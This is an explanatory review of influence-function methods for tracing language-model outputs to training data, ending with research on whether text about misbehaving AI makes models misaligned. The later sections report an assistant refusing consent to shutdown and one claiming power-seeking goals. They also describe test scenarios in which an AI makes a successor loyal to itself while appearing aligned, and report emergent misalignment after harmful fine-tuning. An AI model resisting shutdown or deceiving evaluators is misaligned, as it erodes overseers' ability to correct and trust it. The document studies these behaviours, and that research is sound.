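The simplest alternative drops the Hessian and multiplies the query's gradient by the document's. Two texts then get a high score if training on them would push the parameters in similar directions. TracIn adds up these products over several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Without a curvature correction, however, a few parameters with large gradients can dominate the score. When Grosse and colleagues scored documents without this correction on a model with 810 million parameters, the top-ranked sequences had no noticeable relationship to the query. EK-FAC also agreed better than gradient products with the local response it is meant to estimate, and did about as well as LiSSA, an older and much slower way of handling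 the Hessian.

TrackStar is a compromise from Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. It turns the gradient of each text $z$ into a shorter list of numbers,

$$g(z) = R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z,\theta)}{\sqrt{V}},$$

and the score is the cosine similarity between the query's list and the document's. $V$ holds the typical squared size of each parameter's gradient, so dividing by its square root stops a few parameters from dominating. $P$ is a random projection that compresses billions of entries to 65,536. $R$ is a rough substitute for the Hessian, which the researchers computed partly from the queries themselves. It plays down whatever all the queries have in common, such as the wording of a question template. Taking the cosine removes the effect of gradient length, which otherwise favors long and irrelevant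 documents.

The compressed gradients don't depend on the query, so researchers can store them and reuse them for any later query. Chang and colleagues stored them for all 365 million passages, about 160 billion tokens, in the training corpus of an 8-billion-parameter model. The index took up 87 terabytes.

The researchers tested the rankings on 5,415 facts. They retrieved ten passages for each fact, trained the finished model for one step on each passage separately, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The table compares TrackStar with two stripped-down versions of it and with BM25, a search method that only matches words.

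| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Change in the answer's probability (points) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83 |
| Gradient product | 1.5% | +0.04 |
| Gradient cosine | 39.3% | +1.95 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11 |

Most of the improvement over the plain gradient product comes from removing the effect of length. The change in probability measures the effect of training a finished model on the passage once more, which may differ from the passage's effect when the model first trained on it.

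### From documents to domains

Researchers can estimate a domain's effect by adding up the scores of its documents. *TiKMiX* (2025), a method for adjusting the data mixture during pretraining, instead adds up the domain's gradients and computes the influence of the total. Under the formula above, this gives the same result as adding the scores but takes much less computation.

The true effects do not add up in this way, as the four observations show. Removing the 3 leaves the mean at 3, and removing the 6 lowers it to 2. Removing both lowers it to 1.5, a larger shift than the two separate effects combined. The summed influence scores predict a mean of 2.25, which is only half of the true shift. For a mean, the sum captures a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the effect of removing a share $\alpha$ of the data, so it would understate by a fifth the effect of removing a domain that makes up a fifth of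 the data.

Influence functions can still rank groups of documents accurately despite this error. Koh and colleagues retrained simple classifiers after removing groups of up to 25 percent of the training data. The predicted effects were often much too small, but they put the groups in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. The researchers also constructed counterexamples in which the predicted order is wrong. In addition, the classifiers' training loss has a single minimum, which makes them a far easier case than a language model.

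Adding up the influence of individual documents can give the wrong total when the documents are redundant. If a corpus contains a fact a hundred times, removing any one copy changes little, so the sum underestimates the effect of removing them all. The sum overestimates the effect of adding near-duplicates, because two of them may each look valuable although the second adds almost nothing after the first. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this overlap by adding a term for every pair of examples. In the earlier example, where the formula predicted an impossible fall of 0.75 in the loss, the corrected estimate is 0.47, close to the true 0.5. The corrected estimates also matched the results of retraining more closely in classifiers and small image networks. When the researchers chose instruction data for an 8-billion-parameter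 Llama model, picking the examples with the highest ordinary influence scores did worse than picking at random.

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) add in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that removing a document, reweighting it and replacing a mixture are different interventions, and that an estimate for one does not apply to the others. The summed scores for code could therefore at best predict the result of an additive comparison, not a fixed-budget one, in which other text replaces the code. Broad domains can also hide effects that cancel out, as when one kind of web page helps and another hurts.

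When they discuss code, Ruis and colleagues compare each source's share of the top-ranked documents with its share of the sample, instead of summing influence scores. This shows where influential documents are concentrated, but not the size or even the direction of a source's total effect.

### Testing the scores by removal and retraining

Removing a single document is a poor test of the scores, even when researchers have the compute for it. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) points out that randomness in training affects the result, so a method can match the test without being better at finding relevant documents. Most checks therefore remove many highly ranked examples at once.

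Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading comprehension examples, then repeated the process without the 2,000 that EK-FAC ranked highest for a set of test questions. Accuracy averaged 38 percent over five runs, compared with 43 percent when they chose the examples to remove by gradient similarity and 57 percent when they chose them at random. When they removed 1,000 examples, EK-FAC and gradient similarity led to nearly the same accuracy. On a multiple-choice test, the differences were smaller and noisier.

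Influence functions require an output that changes smoothly, but accuracy jumps when an answer flips from wrong to right and otherwise stays constant, so its gradient is zero or undefined. Researchers use the loss on the answer instead. In this experiment, removing the examples lowered accuracy, which suggests that this substitute works, at least for groups of examples in fine-tuning.

The strongest evidence from pretraining comes from a study of grammar. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models with 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and tested whether they preferred grammatical sentences to slightly altered, ungrammatical ones. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they set aside the sentences that contained it and ranked the rest by their influence on a smooth measure of the model's preference. They then removed the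 top 60,000 and retrained from scratch. For every phenomenon and all five starting models, this lowered accuracy on new test sentences more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency did. The median difference was about 12 points. Removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon typically lowered accuracy on another by only 0.3 points.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed all sentences with a certain grammatical feature or fact from the training data, and kept only the test items that a model failed without them. They then knew which sentences the model needed for these items, and could check whether influence scores ranked them above 5 million others. The share of the ten highest-scoring sentences that came from the removed set reached 86 percent for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30 percent for reflexives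 such as "himself" and 35 percent for facts. BM25 found the right sentences for reflexives every time. Among the influence methods, a simplified form of EK-FAC was best on grammar, TrackStar was slightly better on facts, and plain gradient similarity was the weakest on both.

Many of the sentences outside the target set were still related to it. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". The result from Dai and colleagues suggests that such indirect evidence matters, so a low share doesn't necessarily mean the method failed. However, it means a highly ranked document may lack the property a researcher is looking for. Sindlinger and colleagues used a single random seed, and the models in both studies are tiny by current standards.

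### Where the method fails

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, reached a much more negative conclusion. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models on mixtures of harmless and harmful examples. Harmless examples alone left the models' refusals almost intact, so the harmful ones were clearly responsible for the loss of refusals. When half of the examples were harmful, three gradient-based methods usually ranked a harmful one first. When only 8 percent were harmful, they did so between 0.1 and 7.3 percent of the time for the Llama 2 model, no better than picking at random. Comparing the model's internal representations of the texts identified a harmful example 98 percent of the time.

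The researchers blame errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and the definition of influence, since a change in parameters need not produce a matching change in behavior. They did not test EK-FAC, but they tested LiSSA, which Grosse and colleagues found about equally accurate. The formula they give also lacks the correction for gradient length that was very important in TrackStar. Representation similarity cannot fully replace influence functions because it finds texts that resemble the query, and would give a high score to a similar text that the model had never trained on.

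Scoring whole documents can also be too coarse. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Coalson and colleagues, who used EK-FAC to trace toxic output in a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the top-ranked 10 percent of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. The document scores had combined the influence of toxic passages with that of common function words and stray tokens in harmless text. When the researchers instead targeted short stretches of text and suppressed what the model learned from them, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several other studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of deleting or reweighting data.

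### Dependence on the checkpoint

Grosse et al. and Ruis et al. computed their document gradients at the end of pretraining. A document that taught the model something early on may have a small gradient by then, because the model already predicts it well. Chang et al. suspect that this is why their method found fewer supporting passages for the most common facts. The scores also leave out post-training, so they can indicate why the pretrained model was able to produce a certain answer, but not why the finished assistant gave it.

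Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, follow influence over a whole training run without choosing a query. They define the contribution of a batch of text as the amount by which it moves the model toward its final parameters:

$$\text{contribution} = \lVert\theta_{\text{final}}-\theta_{\text{before}}\rVert^2 - \lVert\theta_{\text{final}}-\theta_{\text{after}}\rVert^2,$$

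where the double bars stand for distance. They estimated this for individual texts from the 154 saved checkpoints of each of 18 training runs from the Pythia family. Early in training, science and computing texts were common among the lowest contributors, and literature did relatively well. Later the pattern reversed. It appeared at all six model sizes and with most random seeds.

To check the estimates, the researchers reran parts of the smallest model's training and saved every step. Their correlation with the exact contributions was 0.62 early in training, 0.81 in the middle and 0.95 late, so the estimates are least reliable early on, when literature seemed to matter most. The ranking of the texts hardly changed when the researchers measured the distance to a checkpoint just before the end of training, but it changed considerably when they used a much earlier one. A TracIn-style score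 based on the loss in particular domains did not consistently show the shift from literature to science.

Nishida and colleagues see their result as support for the common practice of adding more mathematics and code late in pretraining. The support is indirect, because distance between parameters does not measure behavior, and the final parameters are not necessarily the best ones. In controlled runs by Aryabumi and colleagues, code helped at the beginning of training as well as at the end, so their evidence for adding it late is mixed.

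## What attribution shows about reasoning and factual answers

A language model that solves a problem may have seen the solution during training, or it may have learned the method from documents about other problems. Training data from one domain can help with questions it doesn't cover if the model learns methods from it, but not if the model only memorizes solutions. Researchers can't tell which happened from a benchmark score, but they may be able to by identifying the training documents that influenced the answer.

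Grosse and colleagues looked for such documents with four pretrained models of 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. In most experiments, they searched at least 10 million sequences of training text. Many of the prompts and answers came from conversations with an early AI assistant built on a larger model than any of the four, so the results may not hold for that assistant.

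### Larger models and more abstract connections

For the smallest model, influential text usually shared words with the prompt and little else. One prompt was a question about how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. A highly influential text for the smallest model was a legal document about the clips that secure an elevator. The two most influential texts for the largest model were a worked trigonometry problem and an explanation of how to average the number of friends in a group. Another prompt was an unfinished Python program for binary search, a way of finding an item in a sorted list. For that prompt, an influential text for the smallest model repeated the letters A, B and C, while one for the largest model was a binary search written in Java.

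The researchers picked some of these examples because they were interesting, and they set aside texts whose influence came from only a few tokens. But crowdworkers who compared seven prompts with the top-ranked texts for each one found most of the texts relevant.

Direct copying seems to be rare. When the answer was a famous passage, the top-ranked texts always contained that passage, so the method can detect memorization. For ordinary answers, no single text dominated. In a check of eight prompts, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1, where a score of 1 means that one more copy of a text would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. Influence was still very uneven, with the top 1 percent of sequences accounting for 12 to 52 percent of all positive influence in the 22-billion-parameter model.

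The influence of a training sentence on a factual answer depended heavily on word order. The researchers wrote sentences about an invented president, Zorald Pfaff of the Republic of Astrobia, and measured their influence on the model's response to a prompt that gives the office and asks for the name. Sentences that mentioned the office before Pfaff had a strong influence. Reversing the order weakened it, and deleting the office from the reversed sentence made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. A corpus can therefore contain a fact in a form that has little influence on the answer to a particular question. Over a full training run, a model might still learn to connect the two directions.

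### An assistant that objects to being shut down

In one conversation, a user told the assistant that it was about to be shut down and asked for its consent. The assistant refused and wrote that it enjoyed living and learning. For the largest model, the most influential text was a science fiction scene in which Hal, a ship's computer, seems lonely and asks the crew why they have to leave. The second most influential was a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert. Most of the other top texts were science fiction about humanlike machines, which often wanted to survive. For the smallest model, the top texts included passages about colonial bishops and Israeli politics that happened to contain words such as "continue" and "existing".

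In two other conversations, the assistant played a dangerous AI. It described how a superintelligent agent would make paperclips and defend its factory, and it said its own goals were to gain power and resources. For the largest model, the most influential texts were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from AI, so warnings about misaligned AI may have helped the model imitate a misaligned AI.

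Grosse and colleagues found no near-copies of these answers in the training text and concluded that the model was imitating a type of character rather than particular sentences. They consider this only weak evidence that the model hadn't planned how to reach a goal, because the ability to plan might come from so many texts that none ranks highly.

### Reasoning compared with factual recall

Ruis and colleagues used the same method to compare how models reason with how they recall facts. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, pretrained on the same data. For each question, they ranked a sample of 5 million documents (2.5 billion tokens).

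Each model answered 40 factual questions, half of them correctly, and worked through 40 simple mathematics problems step by step. Twenty of these problems were the same for both models and asked for the slope of a line through two points. The other 20 were two-step arithmetic for the smaller model, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and linear equations for the larger one, such as 5x + 21 = 91. The researchers chose kinds of problem that the model could solve at least 80 percent of the time. They also wrote 20 control questions per model that looked similar but contained the answer, for example by stating a line's slope and then asking for it.

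#### The same documents help with the same procedure

Each of the 5 million documents has a score for every question, so the researchers could measure how strongly the scores for two questions correlate. A high correlation means that the same documents tend to help or hurt both answers. The average correlation for pairs of factual questions was 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.03 in the larger one. The average for pairs of slope questions in the smaller model was 0.32.

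Some of this correlation could come from similar wording, so the researchers found the highest correlation between each kind of problem and any question that needs no reasoning. They then counted how many pairs of problems had a higher correlation than that.

| Kind of problem | Model | Pairs above that level, out of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35 billion parameters | 138 |
| Slopes | 7 billion parameters | 120 |
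| Two-step arithmetic | 7 billion parameters | 84 |
| Linear equations | 35 billion parameters | 34 |

The evidence for a shared procedure is good for slopes but weak for linear equations, where Ruis and colleagues attribute most of the correlation to superficial similarities. Format affects the correlation even for slopes. Two of the smaller model's answers reached the same result, −22, by the same steps, but correlated at only 0.55, apparently because one had fewer line breaks.

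Influence scores for different kinds of reasoning mostly did not correlate. A document that helps a model calculate slopes generally does not help it solve equations. Models seem to apply the procedures in these documents to new numbers but not to new methods. This is much narrower than the general improvement in reasoning that many developers expect from code. The two models' scores for the same question also had an average correlation of just 0.02, so a small model's scores poorly predict which documents will influence a larger one.

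#### Each document matters less

Long answers contain more information than short ones, so the researchers divided each influence score by the amount of information in the answer. By this measure, individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers. Total influence also varied less between reasoning questions than between factual ones. The total for a factual question depends heavily on whether the sample includes the few documents that matter. These differences were larger in the larger model.

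In the larger model, the top-ranked documents accounted for a slightly greater share of the total influence for reasoning than for facts, which does not fit the idea that reasoning draws on a broader set of documents. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may have to be trained on a fact many times to memorize it, which would spread the influence over many documents. They also warn that the result may be noise, since the top document for the most extreme reasoning question was unrelated to that question.

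The low scores for reasoning could also come from leaving out the attention layers, which may help solve these problems. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested leaving them out on a tiny model. Without the attention layers, the accuracy score of the influence estimates fell from 0.612 to 0.523. Those layers held a quarter of the parameters studied but contributed 14.5 percent of the influence. This drop in accuracy is tolerable for general text, but the test did not cover arithmetic, where attention may matter more.

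#### Answers and methods in the top documents

For each question, Ruis and colleagues then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer, with the help of a larger Cohere model, and checked the matches by hand.

| Questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

The 7.4 percent corresponds to two questions, although two out of 40 would be 5 percent. The solution steps for both were in separate documents. The larger model's lower share is probably due to its more obscure factual questions, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened.

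An answer can be missing from the top 500 documents because the sample doesn't contain it, so the researchers searched part of the rest of the sample. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, they found the answer to at least one step there. For the slope and equation problems together, they found answers to only three steps. Answers missing from the top documents are therefore informative for arithmetic but not for the other two kinds of problem.

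Documents that contained the answer to a reasoning step still had some influence. For the smaller model, the researchers found 43 such documents, and 9 of them ranked in the top 1,000. By chance, only one document in 5,000 would rank that high. The true share is probably lower than 9 in 43, because the researchers searched the top ranks more thoroughly. For facts, 35 of the 73 documents that contained the answer ranked in the top 1,000.

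The top documents most often contained a method. Documents that show how to calculate a slope, in code or in a formula, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. One was a short JavaScript function that computes the equation of a line, and another was a multiple-choice question about the slope formula. A worksheet on the order of operations ranked second for the arithmetic problem (5 − 3) × 12. One of its solutions includes the step 5 − 3, but the worksheet was also among the top ten documents for 10 other arithmetic problems, so the method probably mattered more than the matching numbers.

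#### Code at both ends of the ranking

The most influential documents for reasoning came disproportionately from mathematics, scientific papers, code and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Ruis and colleagues report that Stack Exchange was about ten times as common in the top ranks as in the pretraining data, and other code about twice as common. In the top 50 documents, Stack Exchange was 50 times as common as in the pretraining data for the smaller model and 62 times for the larger one. For factual questions, Wikipedia was five to six times as common in the top 50 as in the pretraining data, and a collection of mathematics and trivia was 16 to 27 times as common.

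Code was also overrepresented at the bottom of the ranking, among the documents that made the models' answers less likely. When the researchers classified documents by content rather than source, code made up the vast majority of those that appeared most often at either end. Code was also overrepresented for the control questions, which require no reasoning. The result therefore shows that code strongly affects answers of this type, but not that the effect is helpful overall or specific to reasoning. The researchers leave open what makes some code helpful and other code harmful.

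### Documents outside the sample

Ruis and colleagues raise the possibility that the models do retrieve their reasoning from a few rare documents, which would reverse the study's conclusion. The random sample of 2.5 billion tokens may have missed those documents, in which case the study ranked only documents of minor importance.

They give three reasons to doubt this. First, the top-ranked documents are clearly relevant to the questions, while documents containing the answers to many of the steps are in the sample but rank low. Second, the correlations between questions of the same kind are highly significant. Third, the control questions, which look similar but need no reasoning, mostly do not show the same correlations. They add that a model would hardly need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers.

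The first reason is convincing for arithmetic, where the sample did contain many of the steps. The second is weaker than it sounds, because with 5 million documents even a tiny correlation is statistically significant. The controls are more useful because they provide a baseline, which most pairs of slope questions exceed and most pairs of equations do not. Rare documents may also have an influence, but the sample does show that documents about a method affect the answers to many questions that use it.

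The study covers only simple mathematics and leaves out the influence of the fine-tuning data. Other researchers cannot repeat the search because Cohere's pretraining data is not public, but fully open models remove that obstacle. Ettinger and colleagues released Olmo 3's training data partly so that researchers could trace a model's reasoning back to it. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced moral reasoning in the earlier OLMo 2 using OLMoTrace, which finds training passages that match a model's output. Most of the matches came from pretraining data, though answers in languages other than English drew more on later stages. The matches were sparse and appeared more in the explanations than in the final decisions, so the model does not seem to have copied its decisions. However, a matching passage did not necessarily influence the answer.

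### Stating a fact and influencing its recall

In a comparison of search methods, Chang and colleagues found that word matching is more reliable than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but the passages TrackStar finds have more effect on the model. They confirmed this with 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, some of them labeled with the facts they state. One training step on a sentence that states the fact raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 0.52 percentage points. A step on a sentence chosen by TrackStar raised it by 0.90 points, although many of those sentences do not state the fact.

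Many of the other influential passages contain part of the question or the answer. For facts that appear 100 to 1,000 times in the training data, nearly 40 percent of the top passages state the fact, and about another 40 percent contain at least part of a name from it. When the model correctly named Addis Ababa as the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a different man named Alemayehu. For a question about one man's native language, the top passage was about his birth in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. Some passages were irrelevant, such as a podcast page that ranked first for the city where Cadillac was founded.

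The gap narrowed as models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters and as training continued, so better models seem to rely more on passages that state the fact. But the gap did not close, which complicates comparing facts with reasoning. In the study by Ruis and colleagues, the top documents lacked the answer for 45 percent of the smaller model's factual questions and 70 percent of the larger model's. A missing answer is therefore weak evidence of reasoning on its own, and documents that show a method are better evidence.

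Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 wrong answers, though they did not test honesty. For 28.5 percent of these answers, they found a passage that supports the answer, often because the answer was also correct. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor when the expected answer was comedian. Most of the other passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model was guessing from associations between names, places and languages. Unlike the popular myths that TruthfulQA tests, errors like these probably come more from missing knowledge than from false statements in the training data.

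### What the rankings can show about code

Because code appears at both ends of the ranking, its total effect could go either way. Suppose that code makes up 10 percent of a sample, but 20 percent of both the 1,000 most helpful documents and the 1,000 most harmful ones. If the helpful code adds 30 to an answer's total score and the harmful code subtracts 30, the estimated effect of removing all of it is zero. If the harmful code subtracts 40, removing all the code should improve the answer, even though code is twice as common among the most helpful documents as in the sample. (These numbers are invented.)

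The rankings are therefore compatible with ablations in which code helps, hurts or makes little difference. Petty and colleagues similarly found that training on code made scores vary more across tasks without significantly changing the average. The rankings are also consistent with the results of Zhao and colleagues, who removed only pure code and kept question-and-answer pages. The high rank of Stack Exchange pages fits the view that documents mixing code with explanation matter most, although some of those pages may be about mathematics and contain no code. But one of the most helpful documents, the JavaScript function for slopes, is ordinary code.

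Both kinds of evidence suggest that the method a document demonstrates matters more than its domain. Waheed and colleagues found that pseudocode often worked as well as real code, and the documents that influenced answers about slopes included formulas as well as programs. A developer who wants better arithmetic might therefore gain more from varied worked examples than from a larger share of code.

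Retraining could test whether these rankings are right. Ruis and colleagues removed highly ranked examples only from fine-tuning data. In pretraining, researchers could remove the code ranked most helpful from one model's data, the code ranked most harmful from another's, and the same amount of randomly chosen code from a third's. If the rankings are right, the first model should get worse at the chosen problems and the second should get better. An ablation that removes all the code measures only the net effect of the helpful and harmful code.

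## Pretraining with more or less text about how AI systems behave

Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that models misbehave partly because their training text describes AI systems as misbehaving. Training corpora contain many science fiction stories about humanlike machines, along with news about AI and essays on how a powerful AI might deceive its developers. When Grosse and colleagues scored training texts by their estimated influence on an assistant's refusal to be shut down, many of the highest-scoring texts were such stories. The scores cannot show whether the model would have answered differently without those stories.

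The proposed mechanism follows from next-token prediction. To continue a conversation with an AI assistant, a pretrained model has to predict what the assistant would write, and descriptions of AI systems elsewhere in its training data are an obvious basis for that prediction.

### Early statements and objections

In *Self-Fulfilling Misalignment Data Might Be Poisoning Our AI Models* (March 2025), Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that training a powerful model to predict a blog post about the bad goals of powerful models makes the model more likely to adopt such goals. Some readers objected that a capable model will learn about deception anyway. Turner replied that his concern was the model's behavior rather than its knowledge, because text that describes AI as deceptive might strengthen the model's own tendency to deceive.

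A few months later, the blogger nostalgebraist (2025) argued in *the void* that developers had invented the assistant as a character but left most of its personality undefined, and that models fill in the rest partly from what people write about language models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, suggests filtering "AI doom" text out of training data, but warns that this might make models less useful for alignment research.

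Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, agreed with most of nostalgebraist's essay *the void* but expected post-training to outweigh any such effect. He imagined a model that could play either a good or a bad character. Discussion of AI risk might shift the odds between them by a couple of bits, roughly a factor of four, while post-training would shift them by far more. Another reader pointed out that a deceptive character could give the same good answers in post-training as an honest one. Post-training would then favor neither, and the factor of four would remain.

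Critics of the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios about dangerous AI, feared that such scenarios could cause the misalignment they describe. The group replies in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that pretraining is a minority influence on a model's values. It expects power-seeking to come mainly from reinforcement learning on hard tasks. It also argues that self-fulfilling effects usually appear only when the relevant documents are very prominent in training, and stories scattered through a web corpus are not. Turner himself called the hypothesis "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

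### Four versions of one model

In January 2026, Tice and colleagues published the first controlled pretraining test of the hypothesis. They trained four main models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data that included multiple-choice questions. They left the default model's data unchanged and removed text about AI from the filtered model's data. For the other two models, they added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of all tokens, in which an AI faces a difficult choice. The AI takes the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's.

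The filter was a blocklist of 685 terms. Some terms, such as "HAL 9000" and "OpenAI", were enough to remove a document on their own, while others counted only in combination, such as "robot" and "dangerous" on the same page. The researchers wanted the list to catch all 230 examples of misalignment text in a labeled sample while removing less than a tenth of the corpus. It removed 9.30 percent of the pretraining data and 7.88 percent of the midtraining data. Much of the removed text has little to do with misbehaving AI, for example a podcast transcript that advertises a networking course and includes a remark that humans would always fight an equally intelligent species.

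The researchers tested all four models on their 4,174 two-choice scenarios. In one scenario, an AI has to design its own successor. It can give the successor the goals its developers specified, or it can make the successor loyal to the current AI's goals while making it look aligned to evaluators.

Of the scenarios, 2,671 were based on articles, essays and podcasts, and other language models wrote synthetic documents about the same situations. One document is a textbook chapter about an AI that designs its successor. It explains what the AI chose and why it rejected the alternative. A batch of about a billion tokens cost roughly $500 and gave each of these scenarios an average of 123 aligned documents and 87 misaligned ones. The other 1,503 scenarios came from a textbook on AI safety and had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect extends to new situations.

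### Results before and after post-training

The table shows the percentage of the time each model picked the misaligned action. After post-training, the models also had a system prompt, a standing instruction that described them as helpful, honest and harmless AI assistants.

| Training data | Matched scenarios, before post-training | Unmatched, before | Matched, after | Unmatched, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
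| Default | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Misaligned examples added | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Aligned examples added | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |

Adding aligned examples had by far the largest effect, and the effect was just as strong on scenarios without matching documents. Filtering lowered the rate by 14 points on matched scenarios and 18 on unmatched ones. Adding misaligned examples raised it by 6 points on matched scenarios but had no measurable effect on unmatched ones.

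The filtered model provides the most direct evidence for the original hypothesis, which is about text already in ordinary corpora. The aligned examples show that developers can change a model's choices by adding documents, but documents this concentrated are very rare on the web. The default model's rates are close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, so before post-training, ordinary web text seems to have left the model with only a weak preference for the aligned action over the misaligned one.

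Post-training, which followed the Olmo 3 recipe except for its final stage of reinforcement learning, narrowed the differences. On matched scenarios, the default model still picked the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on aligned examples. Surprisingly, the model trained on misaligned examples did so less often than the default on both sets of scenarios.

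#### Adding the documents late

Tice and colleagues also trained some versions with the synthetic documents only in midtraining, and others with them only in a final stage of one billion tokens, half of them synthetic. These versions used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens as the main models. The next table gives the misalignment rates on matched scenarios, this time without a description of the model in the system prompt.

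| When the documents were added | Aligned, before post-training | Aligned, after | Misaligned, before | Misaligned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout training | 9.2 | 13.2 | 50.8 | 26.9 |
| Only in midtraining | 6.0 | 24.2 | 67.2 | 44.6 |
| Only in the final stage | 0.9 | 15.2 | 73.5 | 45.7 |
| Never (default model) | 44.7 | 34.9 | 44.7 | 34.9 |

Adding the documents late changed the models more before post-training, but much of the additional gain from aligned documents disappeared after it. The final rate was 15.2 percent when aligned documents were added at the very end and 13.2 percent when they were added throughout. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit without repeating pretraining. Adding them only during midtraining gave a higher rate, 24.2 percent, which does not fit any simple rule about timing.

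The model trained on misaligned examples throughout ended up better than the default, while both models trained on them late ended up about 10 points worse. Long exposure to bad examples might help a model learn to recognize more clearly what post-training is meant to discourage, but Tice and colleagues say they have no clear explanation. The misalignment rate of the model trained on them throughout had already dropped sharply in the first 8.4 billion tokens of midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents stayed the same. The result could also be due to chance, since there was only one training run of this kind.

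#### Telling the model that it is an AI

If text about AI shapes what a model predicts an AI will do, then telling the model that it is an AI should affect its choices. Results after post-training partly support this. Adding the sentence "You are an AI assistant" raised the default model's rate on matched scenarios from 34.9 to 41.0 percent, but barely changed the filtered model's rate (30.8 and 31.4 percent). This is good evidence for the mechanism because it compares each model with itself.

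However, the same sentence lowered the rate of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 44.1 to 29.6 percent, and that of Olmo 2 from 17.3 to 13.0 percent. Both models presumably trained on a lot of text about AI. Without the sentence, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 had a rate of 15.2 percent, close to that of the model with aligned examples, although its developers had not added these documents. Models with longer and more varied training may benefit less from them.

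### Costs and failures

Adding aligned documents lowered the average score on seven general benchmarks from 49 percent to between 45 and 47 percent. The losses were largest when the documents were present throughout training. In that case, the score on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell from 66 to 55, but it stayed at 66 when the same kind of documents were added to the filtered data. Tice and colleagues suspect that differences in data order and ordinary variation between runs explain some of the losses.

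The researchers also trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of Python problems and multiple-choice questions, to see whether harmless fine-tuning would undo the effect. The misalignment rates stayed about the same. An earlier draft, based on about 120 million tokens, reported that the default model and the one trained on misaligned examples returned to their misalignment rates from before post-training. The final result is more encouraging, but the difference suggests that the outcome depends on details of the training.

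The aligned documents did not protect models against emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. The researchers fine-tuned each of the four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All of them began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. For example, the model trained on aligned examples and then on risky financial advice recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

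### Alternative explanations

Tice and colleagues included the unmatched scenarios to check whether the models had only memorized answers, since the synthetic documents describe the same situations as the matched scenarios. The effect was just as large on the unmatched scenarios, so the models did not just memorize individual answers, but they may have learned a simple rule. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of scenarios in the same style, and in many of the published examples the aligned action is to inform the developers or leave the decision to them. A model that had learned to pick this option would do well on both sets.

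The multiple-choice format raises another doubt, because picking an option is much easier than behaving well through a long task. The models Tice and colleagues trained are too weak for agentic tests. To check the questions, the researchers gave them to GPT-5.2, which picked the misaligned answer less than 1 percent of the time when told to be helpful and harmless, and 99 percent of the time when told to act as a misaligned AI. This shows that the labels are mostly clear, but a model can recognize the approved answer without tending to act on it. The models fine-tuned on harmful advice scored much worse on the scenarios, which is better evidence that the test detects real differences in behavior.

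Some models also favor whichever option comes first. The researchers presented each scenario in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50 percent. The default model had the strongest bias, though it was still small. This would have pulled the model's rate toward 50 percent and slightly exaggerated the benefit of the other training data.

Each main model comes from a single run, so chance could have affected the results, though Tice and colleagues cite research suggesting that training is fairly stable across random seeds. Chance can hardly explain the effect of aligned documents. Tice and colleagues added such documents to both filtered and unfiltered data, at three different stages, and all six versions scored below 10 percent on matched scenarios before post-training, although some versions share a pretraining run. Chance is a greater concern for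 the effect of filtering alone and for the odd benefit of misaligned examples, because the evidence for each comes from only one pair of models.

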